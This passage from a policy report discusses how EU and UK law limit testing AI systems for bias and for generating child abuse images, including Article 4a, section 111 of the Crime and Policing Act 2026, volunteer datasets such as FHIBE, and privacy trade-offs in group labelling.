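Article 4a sets the same conditions as the old paragraph. Developers must establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. They must replace names with codes or take similar measures, restrict reuse of the data, control and document who sees them, and not share them with other parties. They must also record why they needed the data, and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

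Some of these safeguards make testing harder. If a developer corrects a bias in March, deletes the race labels and releases a new version in June, it would have to collect the labels again to find out whether the bias had returned. Read literally, the rule against access by other parties also prevents a developer from giving the labels to an outside auditor, who would have to find other test subjects and another legal basis for using their data.

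The exception covers correcting bias as well as detecting it, so a developer could use race data to retrain a model or reweight its examples if nothing less would work. The law limits the purpose for which developers use the data, whether they are testing a model or training it.

The exception also doesn't give companies labels they lack. People don't have to tell a company their race, and Article 4a does not oblige the newly covered organisations to look for bias. Sex and age are not among the specially protected categories, so developers can usually test for gaps by sex or age under the ordinary data protection rules.

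Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that EU member states agreed in October 2026 on a negotiating position for a separate proposal on AI training. Their position would make more personal data available for training, but the proposal is not yet law.

### Images that are illegal to make

Child sexual abuse material is the hardest case. No responsible developer would train on it, and possessing it is a crime. But an image generator trained without it may still be able to produce it by combining things it learned from separate, lawful pictures. The only direct way to test this is to try to generate such an image, and in the UK a successful attempt would be a crime because the law treats AI-made abuse images like photographs.

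The Home Office wrote in a *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) that the law either blocked companies from testing whether their models could produce such images or put them at serious legal risk if they did, so they could not tell when their safeguards failed. The same applied to extreme pornography and to intimate images made without the subject's consent.

Meanwhile, offenders adapt ordinary image generators by training them further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, according to the UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse material, identified 3,443 AI-made abuse videos in 2025. The factsheet gives this as a rise of 26,385%, which implies 13 the year before.

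In November 2025, the government proposed letting ministers authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation to run these tests, according to its press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. The proposal became section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received royal assent on 29 April 2026. The section covers tests of whether someone built or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, and whether anyone could use it to do so.

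The section lets the Secretary of State create a legal defence for testers by regulations and then authorise particular people to rely on it, but it does not itself protect any tester. Parliament has to approve the regulations in draft, though not each authorisation. The regulations can include conditions, fees, and fines for breaches. The Home Office wanted to leave these details until later because the technology changes quickly and it might need to authorise new testers at short notice.

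That power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but the Secretary of State does not appear to have made any regulations yet. Until there are regulations and the first authorisations under them, developers who test their models this way face much the same legal risk as before.

The Act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool built or adapted to generate abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. It was not yet in force in late August 2026. The government says the offence is aimed at offenders who adapt models to do this, not at ordinary AI developers. But once it is in force, a charity that wants to examine an offender's model will need a defence even to possess it, either the testing defence or one of the narrower defences for work such as preventing crime.

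Section 111 concerns testing, so even a working defence might not cover a developer who wanted to train a detector on abuse images, as OpenAI trained one on legal explicit pictures. The section also doesn't require anyone to run tests. Some campaigners said at the time that the government should do more, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*.

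A developer without authorisation can still test part of the system. Staff can disconnect the image generator and check whether the filter in front of it rejects forbidden requests. This shows how well the filter works, but it doesn't show what the model would generate without it. That matters more for a model with published weights, since users can remove the filter.

The EU has a similar problem. The regulation that moved the bias exception also bans AI systems intended to generate child abuse images, as well as systems that can foreseeably and reproducibly generate them and lack adequate safeguards. It lists cleaning the training data as one possible safeguard, alongside refusals and checks on output. Its preamble says that the ban should not prevent testers from checking whether a system complies, but only where national law gives them a defence. In a country without such a defence, developers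 would have to prevent their systems from generating these images but could not lawfully test whether they do.

### Testing on volunteers

When data are private but lawful, a developer can ask people to provide test data. The best-known image dataset of this kind is Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), released in November 2025. It has 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. The people pictured agreed to this use, received payment and can withdraw later. They also described themselves, so nobody had to guess their ancestry or age from a photograph.

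Such descriptions can help explain an error as well as reveal it. Sony's researchers found that some models were less accurate for people who use the pronouns "she" and "her", and traced part of the gap to their more varied hairstyles. A test set labelled only by sex would have shown the gap but not that hairstyles contributed to it.

FHIBE's main limitation is its size. If an auditor divided its participants into ten equal groups, each would have about 200 people. A measured error rate of 5% in one group would have a 95% confidence interval of about three percentage points either way. Two hundred people form only 19,900 pairs, too few to measure a false match rate of one in 100,000. Withdrawals are a smaller problem, because a later test on the remaining people isn't exactly comparable with an earlier one.

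The British police test shows that a few hundred volunteers can be enough to reveal large differences in false alarms. But its gallery consisted of real custody photographs of people who had not volunteered. Building a gallery of that size from people who consented would be very expensive.

Volunteers may also differ from people who don't volunteer, as in the Australian vaccination study. A consented test set can therefore miss the same people as a consented training set, so a good result on it may be falsely reassuring.

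### Labels that the developer never sees

A trusted third party could also hold the sensitive data. NIST does something like this when it runs companies' face recognition algorithms on government photographs that the companies never receive. To check a lending model for differences by race, a lender could send the third party a code for each customer and the model's decision. The third party would match the codes to race labels that customers had given it in confidence, and return only the error rate for each group.

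Group figures can still reveal information about individuals. If one report covers 11 people from a minority and the next covers 12, and the lender knows that only one customer joined in between, the lender can infer that customer's race. The third party can prevent this by withholding results for small groups or adding random noise to them. But this makes it harder to test for bias in the groups that most need to be examined, and whose results are already the least precise.

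An auditor without group labels can infer them from a name, address, face or writing style, but the errors can be large. In system B, the true error rates were 12.5% for the minority and 2.1% for the majority. Suppose a classifier guesses group membership correctly for 90% of the people in each group.

| Inferred group | Minority members | Majority members | Errors | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
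| Minority | 360 | 960 | 65 | 4.9% |
| Majority | 40 | 8,640 | 185 | 2.1% |

The measured gap shrinks from more than 10 percentage points to less than 3, because almost three quarters of the people labelled as minority belong to the majority. Real classifiers can be as inaccurate, as Deas and colleagues found when they checked one that labels dialects.

If the auditor knows how often the classifier mislabels people in each group, they can use simple algebra to calculate the groups' true error rates. This works only if the audited system makes errors as often on people the classifier mislabels as on others in their group. That may not be true, because someone whose face is unusual for her group could be harder both to classify and to recognise. The auditor also needs to know some people's actual groups to measure the classifier's mistakes, so inferring group membership reduces the need for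 sensitive data but doesn't remove it.

### Privacy objections

The most serious objection is that the records can still exist after the company no longer needs them. A thief or a hostile government could use a list of customers' race, religion or sexual orientation to find and harm those customers. Supporters of testing reply that a company needs labels only for a sample, can store them separately and can delete them afterwards, as Article 4a requires. These measures lower the risk, but customers still have to trust that the company has deleted the labels.

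Supporters also point out that a model trained without race labels can still discriminate, because it can infer race from other details, even when faces are blurred. A company that refuses to collect labels may only prevent itself from noticing the discrimination. This is a good reply to companies that treat missing labels as proof of fairness, but a weaker one to a customer who doesn't want anyone to classify her, especially by guesswork, because inferring her race creates a new sensitive record.

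Testing also requires data from a larger share of a small group. Suppose an app has 100,000 users, 1,000 of whom belong to a minority, and its developer wants 400 labelled people from each group. The developer would need 40% of the minority to disclose their identity, compared with 0.4% of the majority. A shared dataset such as FHIBE reduces this burden because many developers can use data from the same volunteers, though those volunteers may not resemble the app's users. If too few people from the minority agree, the developer can report that the group's error rate is unknown instead of publishing only an average for all users, which would hide this.
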